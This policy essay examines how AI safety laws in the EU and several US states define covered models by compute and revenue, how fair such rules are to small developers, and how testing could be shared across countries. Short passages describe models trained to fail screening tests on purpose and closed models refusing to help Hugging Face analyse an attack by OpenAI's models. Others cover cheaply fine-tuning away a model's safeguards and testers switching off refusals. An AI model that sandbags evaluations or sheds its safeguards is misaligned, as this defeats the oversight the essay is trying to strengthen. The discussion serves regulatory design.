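| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Roughly, models above 10^23 operations that can generate language, images or video | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Models above 10^25, plus any that the Commission designates | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
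| California, all frontier developers | Developers of general models above 10^26 | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| California, large frontier developers | The same, with annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report on risks from internal use, usually every three months |
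| New York, from January 2027 | The same two tiers | Similar duties, but report incidents within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement every two years and share the regulator's costs |
| Illinois, in stages from January 2027 | The same two tiers | Similar to New York, but large developers renew the statement every year and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor annually |
| Anthropic's proposal | Models above 10^25 from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Test models, publish summaries, have an independent evaluator review the findings, keep models secure; the government could block a release |

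Training a model with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's upper threshold, only creates a presumption that it has "high impact capabilities", which is the legal test reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users and access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

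California's revenue threshold exempts smaller developers from only part of the law. A start-up with no revenue that trains a model above 10^26 operations must still publish the basic facts and report incidents. New York also gives smaller frontier developers these duties, but the main penalty clause in the New York State Senate text names only large ones, so a small developer that failed to report an incident would apparently face no fine under that clause.

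The state laws also limit which dangers count. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. If a criminal directed a chatbot through every step of an attack on a hospital, the definition might not apply even if many patients died.

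Safety rules can cover models that a developer uses only internally. California's duties for large developers extend to such models. In Europe, using a model in internal processes that are essential to a service the company sells can legally count as putting the model on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt.

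Outsiders can't easily tell which models the laws cover. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026 put three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The top group included no models from Anthropic or Google, probably because outsiders lacked the information for a good estimate. A regulator would need access to a developer's computing records to be sure.

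### Hard cases

In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens this way takes 6 × 10^23 operations, about a seventeenth of the EU's upper threshold. The new model might still gain much of the stronger model's knowledge about breaking into networks.

An earlier version of New York's law covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing. CSIS thinks legislators probably added this provision because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025, and dropped it because developers might find other ways to make small models powerful. The EU could cover a distilled model by designating it, but only after someone noticed what the model could do.

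**Reinforcement learning.** The state laws also count the computation used in this second stage of training. The rule of thumb needs adjusting here because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes another six. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote and learned from 5 trillion tokens of attempts, the total would rise by 1.6 × 10^25 operations to 5.2 × 10^25, still below California's threshold.

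The more serious problem is that all operations count equally, even though practice at hacking probably teaches a model more about breaking into networks than the same amount of computation spent predicting web pages.

**Computation after training.** None of the thresholds in the table counts the computation used to run a model after training. An attacker who has a model try to break into a system fifty times instead of once uses fifty times as much computation and is far more likely to succeed, but the model's legal status stays the same.

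Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model, such as an open-weight one, generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of the EU threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

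Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than either. Retraining it on 100 million tokens of examples in which it obeys dangerous requests would take 2.4 × 10^20 operations, a fifty-thousandth of 1.2 × 10^25. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, officials are supposed to assess case by case whether a modification significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks. But a company that relied on the one-third figure would conclude that it had no new duties.

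SB 53 is unclear about whether a company that modifies another developer's large model counts as a frontier developer. It counts the original training towards the modified model's total computing power, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used". A company that makes small changes to a huge model could reasonably argue that it hasn't used 10^26 operations itself.

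**A small biology model.** Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion letters of DNA, using 3 × 10^23 operations, and the model is good at designing viruses. Probably none of the rules in the table would cover it, because it is too small for most of them and isn't a general-purpose model. The European Commission gives the example of a weather model trained with 10^24 operations, which the EU rules don't cover because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

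Governor Newsom raised this problem in 2024 when he vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, warning that small, specialised models might become "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones it targeted. SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't solve it either. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold would have covered the laboratory's model, along with many harmless ones.

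**Rich companies and weak models.** A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue might train a simple model to answer customers' questions. If revenue were the only test, the chain would have to assess whether its chatbot could help build a biological weapon. All the rules in the table avoid this by also setting a minimum amount of computation.

The opposite and more worrying case is a start-up with $3 billion from investors and no product, which could train one of the world's most capable models. California would place it in the lower tier because it has no revenue, unless a company with large revenues controlled it. New York's original law defined large developers by computation, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators replaced this with California's revenue threshold. Anthropic's alternative of $1 billion in research spending would probably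 cover the start-up. Spending is a better test than revenue here because a developer has to pay for training a frontier model long before the model brings in revenue.

### What companies do just below a threshold

If crossing a threshold is expensive, some companies will try to stay below it. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, studied this using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, which must, for example, set up a works council and follow stricter procedures for collective dismissals. The paper found that firms bunched just below this threshold, with more than twice as many manufacturing firms having 49 employees as having 50.

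One study compared the actual distribution of firm sizes with the one its model predicted without the laws, and estimated that the laws cost firms about as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Much of the damage came from productive firms staying small when they could have grown.

AI developers near a computation threshold could do something similar, and might find it easier than French employers did. A developer planning to train a model with 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut that by 6 per cent and avoid California's law entirely. The model would probably be almost as capable, and the developer could make up the difference by having it use more computation to answer each query.

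A developer that wants to use 10^27 operations, however, would have to give up more than nine-tenths of its training compute to stay below the threshold. Bunching is therefore a problem mainly among companies a little behind the leaders. Its extent will depend on the cost of complying, and there is no good evidence yet that AI developers are doing it.

Legislators can reduce the temptation by introducing duties gradually. California's two tiers do this to some extent, and Illinois gives a company 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer before it has to hire an auditor. Counting the revenue of affiliated companies, as all three states do, makes it harder for a company to avoid the upper tier by splitting up its business.

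Regulators can also move a threshold, but this is difficult to do well. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's 10^25 threshold. Experts and EU governments had called for an update. The Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)) but had not committed to changing it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. Under SB 53, it should favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

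Raising a threshold can leave out models that are still dangerous. The EU wants its upper tier to single out the most advanced models, so it has a reason to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. But the arrival of stronger models doesn't justify a higher threshold, though better defences might, because a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon can still do so after a more capable one appears. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, the model in the worked example would lose its presumption of systemic risk without having changed.

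### The case for a capability trigger

The hard cases all arise because the rules use computation and money as proxies for how dangerous a model is. A trigger based on capability would cover the distilled model, the modified model and the biology model if they were dangerous, and would not cover the supermarket's chatbot. It would also remove the incentive to stop training just below 10^26 operations, because a developer could avoid the rules only by making its model less dangerous.

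The trigger is circular, because a developer would have to test its model to learn whether the law required it to test. If the law left the first test to the developer's discretion, a careless company could avoid its duties by never testing. If the law required a full evaluation of every model, it would cover every developer, and the supermarket would have to pay for practice networks and trials with novices.

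A capability trigger also comes too late for some duties. Protecting a model from theft, for example, has to begin during training, before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. A developer can say in advance that it plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations, but it can only guess how good the model will be at breaking into computer networks.

The EU presumes that a model is highly capable if its training used enough computation, but lets the developer or the Commission show otherwise. This works reasonably well for large models, whose developers have to identify themselves. For a small model, the Commission must find the evidence that it is highly capable, and the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

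### A cheap first test for everyone

Every developer above a low threshold could run a short screening test on its models, and only models that scored high enough to raise concern would need a full evaluation. Suppose these developers release 1,000 models a year, a screening test costs $5,000 and a full evaluation costs $500,000. Fully evaluating every model would cost $500 million. Screening them all and fully evaluating 150 would cost $80 million.

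The screen could use 50 practice networks instead of the 500 in the full cyber test, and a model that broke into at least 20 of them would need a full evaluation. A model that would break into 64 per cent of networks, just above the limit of 62 per cent used earlier, has less than one chance in a thousand of scoring below 20. The small sample is enough because the bar for a full evaluation, 40 per cent, is well below the limit.

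Poor elicitation is a much bigger danger than chance. If a hurried tester with basic tools got only half the performance out of the same model, it would break into about 32 per cent of the networks. It would reach the bar of 20 networks only about one time in seven, so the screen would usually clear a model that ought to fail. Lowering the bar to 10 would catch this model about 98 per cent of the time. It would also cause more false alarms, as a weak model that breaks into 15 per cent of networks would need a full evaluation about one time in five. The lower bar is probably still worthwhile, because a false alarm costs $500,000 and a missed model could cost far more.

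Developers would also have an incentive to do badly on purpose. They could submit a model that refuses to attack anything, or train it to fail on tasks that resemble the screen. With so many developers taking the test, the tasks would leak quickly. A public office or an approved tester should therefore run the screen, using fresh tasks and switching off the model's refusals. It should also give full evaluations to a random sample of the models that pass. Companies that modify an open-weight model would need to repeat the screen before offering it to the public, since the original result might no longer apply.

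Even this system would need a computation threshold to determine which models are screened. The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations is plausible, because developers of general-purpose models above it already have to document their training. Biology models would need their own screen and a lower threshold, because they can be dangerous at a smaller size. Models above 10^25 operations should probably go straight to a full evaluation, so that one of the most capable models couldn't be released unexamined because of a screening mistake.

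Staff would be a constraint. If the EU's 36 evaluators carried out 150 full evaluations a year, each would handle about four, on top of the investigations they already have to run. Private testers could take on some of the work under the safeguards that audits need.

A screening test can work for cyberattacks and some kinds of biological knowledge, where a computer can mark the answers. Nobody has a comparable test for loss of control, so regulators will have to keep relying on the amount of computation to decide which developers to examine more closely for that danger.

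## Whether the same rules are fair to large and small developers

A coverage threshold exempts most small developers, but those above it can still differ greatly in size. Suppose companies L and S have each trained a model that breaks into 64 per cent of the practice networks in the cyber test, where the limit is 62 per cent. L has annual revenue of $50 billion and S has $20 million. Tests, audits, records and the staff to manage them would cost each company $5 million a year. Whether the same rules are fair to both depends on what the rules should make equal.

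### Three ideas of fairness

Under *identical duties*, both companies take the same test, hire an auditor and hold back their models until they pass. The law favours neither.

Under *equal burden*, compliance costs each company the same share of its means. The $5 million is 0.01 per cent of L's revenue and 25 per cent of S's. If S paid at L's rate, it would owe $2,000, which is about half a day's pay for an AI engineer earning $1 million a year.

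Under *equal protection*, people are equally safe from equally dangerous models. A hospital that loses its patient records to a criminal using a chatbot suffers the same harm whether a start-up or a large company developed the chatbot.

These ideas conflict. Identical duties burden S 2,500 times as heavily as L, relative to revenue. Cutting S's duties until they cost $2,000 would equalise the burden, but then nobody would find out that its model is over the limit. Equal protection can even require heavier duties for the smaller company. If L keeps its model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model when someone discovers a new danger. S cannot do this if it publishes its model's weights, so its model would need stricter checks before release to give the public the same protection. Equal burden and equal protection are compatible only if somebody else pays most of S's costs.

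### The case against identical duties

The argument has four steps:

1. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs roughly the same lawyers, records and tests whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.
2. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget.
3. So identical duties give large, established companies an advantage.
4. Established companies know this, and may support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves.

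A good deal of economic research supports the first half of this argument. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, surveyed the research for the Australian Treasury and concluded that uniform requirements burden small businesses more than large ones, relative to their size.

The usual remedy is *tiering*, which means lighter requirements for smaller firms. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) models regulators who tax companies for the harm they do to others, where collecting the tax costs both the company and the agency money. In its model, tiering may leave some people better off and nobody worse off if compliance costs large firms less relative to their size. Suppose a privacy rule prevents $1 of harm per customer and costs any company $50,000 in paperwork. The rule prevents $10 million of harm at a company with 10 million customers but only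 $10,000 at a shop with 10,000 customers, so exempting the shop saves $40,000 more than it loses.

Tiering also changes who bears the heaviest burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2024) uses data on wages and on the tasks in each occupation to estimate how much American companies spent on compliance between 2002 and 2014. The average was between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent of the wage bill, depending on how broadly compliance was defined. The share rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Mid-sized companies spent a share 47 per cent greater than the smallest companies and 18 per cent greater than the largest.

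The smallest companies have a lighter burden in these figures partly because many rules exempt them, while the largest can afford specialists who handle compliance efficiently. An AI law with a size threshold could likewise fall hardest on companies that have just outgrown the exemption. But Trebbi and colleagues did not count fees to outside lawyers and accountants, or separate out the cost of learning the rules. Both costs may be heavier for small firms, so the figures could understate their burden.

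A company may favor a rule that costs it money, because it can gain if the rule costs its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing a dominant firm almost nothing. The dominant firm profits if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Suppose a rule adds 10 cents a month to L's cost of serving a customer and $2 to S's, and the market price rises by 50 cents. L then earns 40 cents more a month on each customer it keeps, even if S stays in business.

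This reasoning needs adjusting for audits and tests. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that Salop and Scheffman analyzed variable costs, which rise with a firm's sales. An annual audit costs the same however many customers S has, so it gives S no reason to raise its prices. L gains mainly if the audit drives S out of the market or discourages another firm from entering.

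Some evidence suggests that AI rules suit established companies. CSIS found that the state AI bills that became law mirrored existing industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. A rule that copies what L already does costs L almost nothing extra and may cost S the full $5 million. But legislators could also copy existing practice simply because they know it can work. And Anthropic's June proposal would exempt companies below its financial thresholds, so it does not seem designed to burden start-ups.

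### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-studied recent case of a demanding technology law that covers companies of every size. It took effect on 25 May 2018, and fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's global revenue.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) examined how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites, using a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded each site's suppliers. One week after the law took effect, sites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained most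 in relative terms.

By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared overall. They lasted longer in advertising, the category regulators scrutinised most, where concentration rose by 25.3 per cent at first and was still 6.3 per cent higher at the end of the year. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until late 2020, and websites may have become less cautious when no penalties came. Strict enforcement might therefore have made the changes last longer.

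The reason for the shift is as relevant to AI as the size of the shift. Small suppliers lost business because customers dropped them, perhaps thinking a well-known supplier was legally safer. Fixed costs may have played no part. A hospital choosing between L's chatbot and S's could reason the same way, in which case helping S with its compliance costs wouldn't change the hospital's choice.

A study of mobile apps found much larger effects, but they are harder to attribute to the law. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 per cent. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements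 and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

The researchers had no proper control group, because the GDPR affected apps worldwide. In the year after it took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7 to 50 per cent in six countries outside the EU. A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) offers another explanation. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time, and its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop.

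The critique is convincing about the apps that disappeared but less so about the drop in new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't have been the cause. But they counted apps, not companies, so their results don't show whether small developers suffered more than large ones.

Other estimates of the GDPR's cost are modest. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review that draws lessons for India, Frey and Presidente found that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 per cent. Demirer and colleagues found that companies stored 26 per cent less data, but that their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The finding that the review treats as most robust is that small firms lost and large ones benefited. It recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the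 largest data processors, as India's law allows.

The evidence supports the claim that a uniform law can help large companies, at least for a while, but the evidence on how much it helps them is weaker. Data protection also differs importantly from frontier AI, because the GDPR applied to millions of small businesses, whereas the AI safety laws with the strictest duties apply to only a few developers.

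### What compliance with AI rules might cost

Forecasts for AI are even less reliable. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable" and describes an attempt to improve on them by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers.

The most common estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act are up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17 per cent of a system's total cost. Both appear in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which takes the 17 per cent from a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues. Because that study covered the Commission's original proposal for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and the 17 per cent applied to a company that was not already doing any of the required work, the figure is a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier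 model.

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that favoured stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models, which were the most demanding under negotiation. For the smallest model it considered, it assumed five extra staff working for three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. It also assumed that the internal evaluation would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in training computation. The table adds up the components of the estimate.

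| Training computation (operations) | Total investment | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Investment grows 33-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the compliance cost grows only 1.7-fold. This supports the claim that compliance costs are largely fixed, even though the estimate's makers used it to argue for stricter rules.

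The percentages are small partly because the investment figures are large. The Future Society counted the purchase of the chips and a year of staff costs, which it based on half of OpenAI's spending on staff in 2022. A start-up might spend €4 million on staff and €1 million on rented chips to train a model with 10^24 operations. The same €0.82 million would add 16 per cent to its costs.

A lower estimate of the investment matters less for a model trained with 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training such a model at about $100 million. The Future Society's figure for compliance would add roughly 1.5 per cent to that, which a company able to raise $100 million could probably afford.

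The compliance cost estimates may be too low for 2026. The Future Society allowed about €100,000 for an outside evaluation of the smallest model and €410,000 for the largest, whereas METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in a single investigation of OpenAI's models. None of the estimates includes the cost of fixing a model that fails or of delaying its release, which could be much larger than the price of the test. A two-month delay would hurt a start-up with six months of cash left far more than it would hurt L.

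### The case for identical duties

The economic argument for exempting small firms assumes that large firms do more harm. According to AcaWiki's *Does Size Matter?*, a summary of a paper by the law professor Steven Bradford, compliance has fixed costs, while the benefit of regulating a business grows with its size, so below some size the rule costs more than it is worth.

That is reasonable for the privacy rule in the earlier example, where each customer faced $1 of harm. It is much less reasonable for a model that can help someone attack a hospital or make a biological weapon, because a single user may be enough to cause severe harm. Suppose S has only 10,000 customers, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one of them uses its model to cause $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100,000, twice the $50,000 cost of the paperwork, however many employees S has. Having more users does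 increase the chance that one of them is malicious, so size still matters somewhat, but being small is a weak reason to exempt a company whose model is known to be dangerous.

Exemptions also give companies a reason to stay small or appear small. Some will stop growing just below a threshold, as French manufacturers did. A large company could pay an exempt contractor to train a model and then license it. The state laws count the revenue of affiliated companies, but that would not stop this if only a contract linked the two firms. *Red Teaming AI Policy* warns that high compliance costs combined with heavy penalties encourage companies to follow the letter of the AI Act while avoiding as much of its substance as they can.

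Buyers also benefit from a common standard. If L's model passed the full cyber test and S's passed an easier version for small companies, a hospital would have to know how the tests differ to compare the models. Many hospitals would just buy from L. The GDPR evidence suggests that small suppliers do face this danger, and a common pass mark could reduce it. Because S is not well known, a certificate that means the same as L's is more valuable to S than to L.

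These arguments support identical tests and pass marks for equally dangerous models much better than they support identical paperwork. A hospital doesn't benefit if S produces as much documentation as L. But some process duties take so little effort that there is little reason to vary them by developer size. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of registering models above a certain cost or amount of computation with the government, which would help officials see what developers are building and has little downside.

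### What smaller and open-weight developers say

Cohere, whose chief executive made the "cartel" charge, wants standards based on evidence. Its paper *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* uses credit ratings as an example. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on capital, so it gave three agencies official status without publishing criteria for others to obtain it. Twenty-five years later, there were still only three. Small AI companies therefore need a published route to approval as much as they need a low fee.

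Cohere (2025) also gives a reason to vary duties by use, arguing in its safety framework that a model's risks depend on how a company deploys it, who can use it and what data it can reach. A model that searches a bank's internal reports does offer fewer opportunities for misuse than a public chatbot. But this argument doesn't extend to models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't control who uses the copies or for what. Cohere has released its most powerful language model, Command A+, with downloadable weights, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*.

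Other small developers worry about being left out. In August, the White House agreed its unpublished testing framework with a group of leading companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported fears among smaller and open-source laboratories that such frameworks would entrench closed models with a "government-approved" label. The framework appeared to exclude open-weight models. Some people thought this would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Others thought it could be worse for them than inclusion, because customers might prefer the approved models. Open-weight companies didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

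Exempting developers from a test can therefore harm them. Letting them take it voluntarily would solve part of this problem, if they can afford it and the test suits open-weight models.

The best-known defence of open-weight models came from a much larger company, Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter in July. It had 25 signatories at first and more than 50 within days. BetaKit reports that the letter called for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against the misappropriation of American models, instead of restrictions on open-source ones. Cohere signed, and its co-founder Nick Frosst warned that AI would be "just another piece of tech oligarchy control" if users did not control it.

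But Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI also signed the letter, so it is a poor guide to what small developers want. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* says that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips if there are more models, while Anthropic, the most notable company not to sign, sells access to closed ones. Two other sellers of closed models did sign, which suggests that commercial interest doesn't fully explain companies' positions.

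Supporters of open weights also cite public safety. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack by OpenAI's models, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. A rule that removed open models from the market would have left the company with fewer ways to respond. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replies that nobody can recall open models once they are released. Both points concern equal protection, but they conflict because the same open model can help both an attacker and a defender.

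Most of these companies have less to fear from current proposals than the general debate suggests. The thresholds in California and the EU exempt most small companies from the strictest duties. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counted fewer than ten developers in early 2025 with models trained using more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The number has grown since, but few of the newcomers are small businesses. The difficult cases are small companies with unusually dangerous models and growing companies that have just crossed a threshold.

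### Forms of relief

A regime can help these companies without treating their models as harmless. The forms of relief differ in how far they keep the text of the rules, the measurement, the pass mark and the consequence for failing the same for all developers.

| Relief | Sameness it gives up |
|---|---|
| Publicly funded tests | None, since only the payer changes |
| Shared test facilities | None, if every developer can use them |
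| Fees scaled to revenue | The text, but only on payment |
| Simpler paperwork | The text |
| Longer deadlines | The consequence, until the deadline |
| Lower maximum fines | The consequence |
| Exemptions for low volumes | All four, for the exempt developer |

**Publicly funded tests** come closest to satisfying both equal burden and equal protection. If 20 small developers a year each needed a full evaluation at $500,000, the total would be $10 million, which is trivial for a government. S would still have to pay for staff to work with the testers and for any repairs to its model. If tests were free, developers might also keep submitting new versions until they passed by luck or learned the tasks. The government could pay for the first test and one repeat, and charge for the rest.

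**Fees scaled to revenue** would shift the cost from taxpayers to larger developers. Suppose L, S and a third company with $2 billion in revenue all need the same evaluation, which costs $1 million per company. If they share the $3 million bill in proportion to revenue, L pays about $2.88 million, the third company $115,000 and S about $1,150. A well-funded start-up with no revenue would pay nothing, so a fee based on spending would be fairer. L might also object that it is subsidising its competitors. It would be, but it also benefits if no developer's model causes a disaster that turns the public against AI.

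**Shared facilities** reduce the total cost as well as redistributing it. S would not have to build 500 isolated practice networks that it uses twice a year. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, according to a California Legislature analysis. Besides computing power, a cluster would need its own staff who know how to test for dangerous abilities. It would be a valuable target for thieves if many developers' models were on it.

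Under the EU's AI Act, small and medium-sized companies can provide simpler documentation for high-risk systems, pay lower fees for conformity assessment, and get priority access to sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. This year's amendment extended some of this relief to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps. This may help with the peak in relative compliance costs that Trebbi and colleagues found among mid-sized companies.

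The Act also reduces small companies' maximum fines. The limit for the most serious violations is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A small company with a turnover of €20 million therefore faces a maximum of €1.4 million instead of €35 million. This weakens deterrence only a little, because a company of that size couldn't pay €35 million anyway. But it would be a mistake to apply the same leniency to a ban on releasing a dangerous model, because that would expose the public to the danger.

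Addressing Cohere's complaint would also require helping small companies take part in writing the rules. The European Commission says its StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts. That averages less than €8,000 each, which is enough for travel and a few weeks of work but not for the years a standard can take.

**Longer deadlines** suit some duties better than others. An extra year to prepare a quality manual does little harm, but an extra year before a dangerous model needs testing could cover two generations of models. If S publishes its weights during that year, the deadline comes too late. Large companies also want more time. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) describes a letter in which 46 chief executives joined the pressure on the EU to "stop the clock". When the EU later postponed its duties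 for high-risk systems, the delay applied to companies of every size. RAND research shows that this is a common problem, since measures meant for small businesses can help large ones just as much, or fail altogether.

Exemptions for low volumes come from car regulation. In the United States, a company that makes no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can apply for a temporary exemption from a safety standard if complying would cause it substantial economic hardship and it has tried in good faith to comply. This is tolerable because the number of cars limits the number of people at risk. The number of employees or customers at an AI company does not limit the risk in this way, because a single customer can do enormous damage and a model that is downloaded once can be copied a million times.

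The closest equivalent for AI would depend on access to the model rather than company size. A developer might qualify for lighter duties if it stored the weights securely on its own servers, served only 50 vetted businesses, and kept records of what each one did. Both S and a specialist division of L could qualify. Either would have to take the full test before publishing the weights or opening the service to the public.

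## Whether common standards can hold across borders

A government can stop a company on its own territory from releasing a model, but it has no such power over a company abroad. If a foreign developer publishes the weights of a model that breaks into 64 per cent of the practice networks, a criminal in Ohio can download them, whatever limit American law sets. Ahead of President Trump's May meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

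### Four degrees of commonality

Countries can have more or less in common without handing their powers to a world regulator.

| Degree | What countries share | What each still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Definitions, such as what counts as a serious incident | Whether to require any tests |
| Shared test methods | Tasks, elicitation and scoring | Who runs the test, the pass mark, the consequence of failing |
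| Mutual recognition | Acceptance of one another's results or approvals | Which rules to take part in, and enforcement at home |
| One regime | The rules and an authority that applies them | Little, within the regime's subject |

Suppose a Canadian laboratory reports that a model broke into 60 per cent of the test networks. With a shared vocabulary, Japanese officials would know what the laboratory counts as a break-in. With shared methods, they could repeat the test and expect a similar score. Under mutual recognition, they wouldn't need to repeat it, and under a single regime, one authority would decide for both countries.

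A country can recognise another country's test result more easily than its approval. Japan could accept Canada's result and still apply a stricter limit of 55 per cent, so the model would be legal in Canada but illegal in Japan. To accept Canada's approval, Japan would also have to accept Canada's pass mark.

### How a Dutch approval counts in Japan

The car industry has used mutual recognition since 1958, when a group of European countries made a United Nations agreement on vehicle approval. The agreement now has more than 50 parties, including Japan and the EU. Separate UN regulations cover headlamps, brakes, seat belts and so on, and each country chooses which to apply.

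A maker can take a new headlamp to the Dutch authority, which arranges for a laboratory to test it under the UN regulation. If the lamp passes, the maker marks it "E4", the code for a Dutch approval. If Japan applies the same regulation, it must then accept the lamp without testing it again. The Dutch authority must also check that the factory keeps making lamps that match the approved one. If Japanese officials find lamps that don't match, they notify the Dutch authority and can ban the lamps until the maker fixes the problem.

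The United States stayed out mainly because the agreement is based on government approvals, whereas American manufacturers certify their own cars. In 1998 the United States joined a second agreement, which China has also joined. Its members write technical regulations by consensus. A country that votes for a regulation must start its own process for adopting it but may still decide against it, and no country has to accept another's approvals. Countries with similar systems reached the third degree of commonality, while the United States and China reached only the second.

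The American position on AI is similar. The United States has no formal approval process before release, so other countries could recognise only its test results. Recognition would also be riskier for AI than for headlamps. Small differences in method can change a score, as the safety institutes' joint exercises showed, so developers could take their models to the most lenient tester.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Anyone may read the test for a headlamp, but few governments would give a rival 500 practice networks with solutions. Two countries that distrust each other could share the test method, each build their own tasks, and then compare scores on a model they can both download.

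### What governments and companies have agreed

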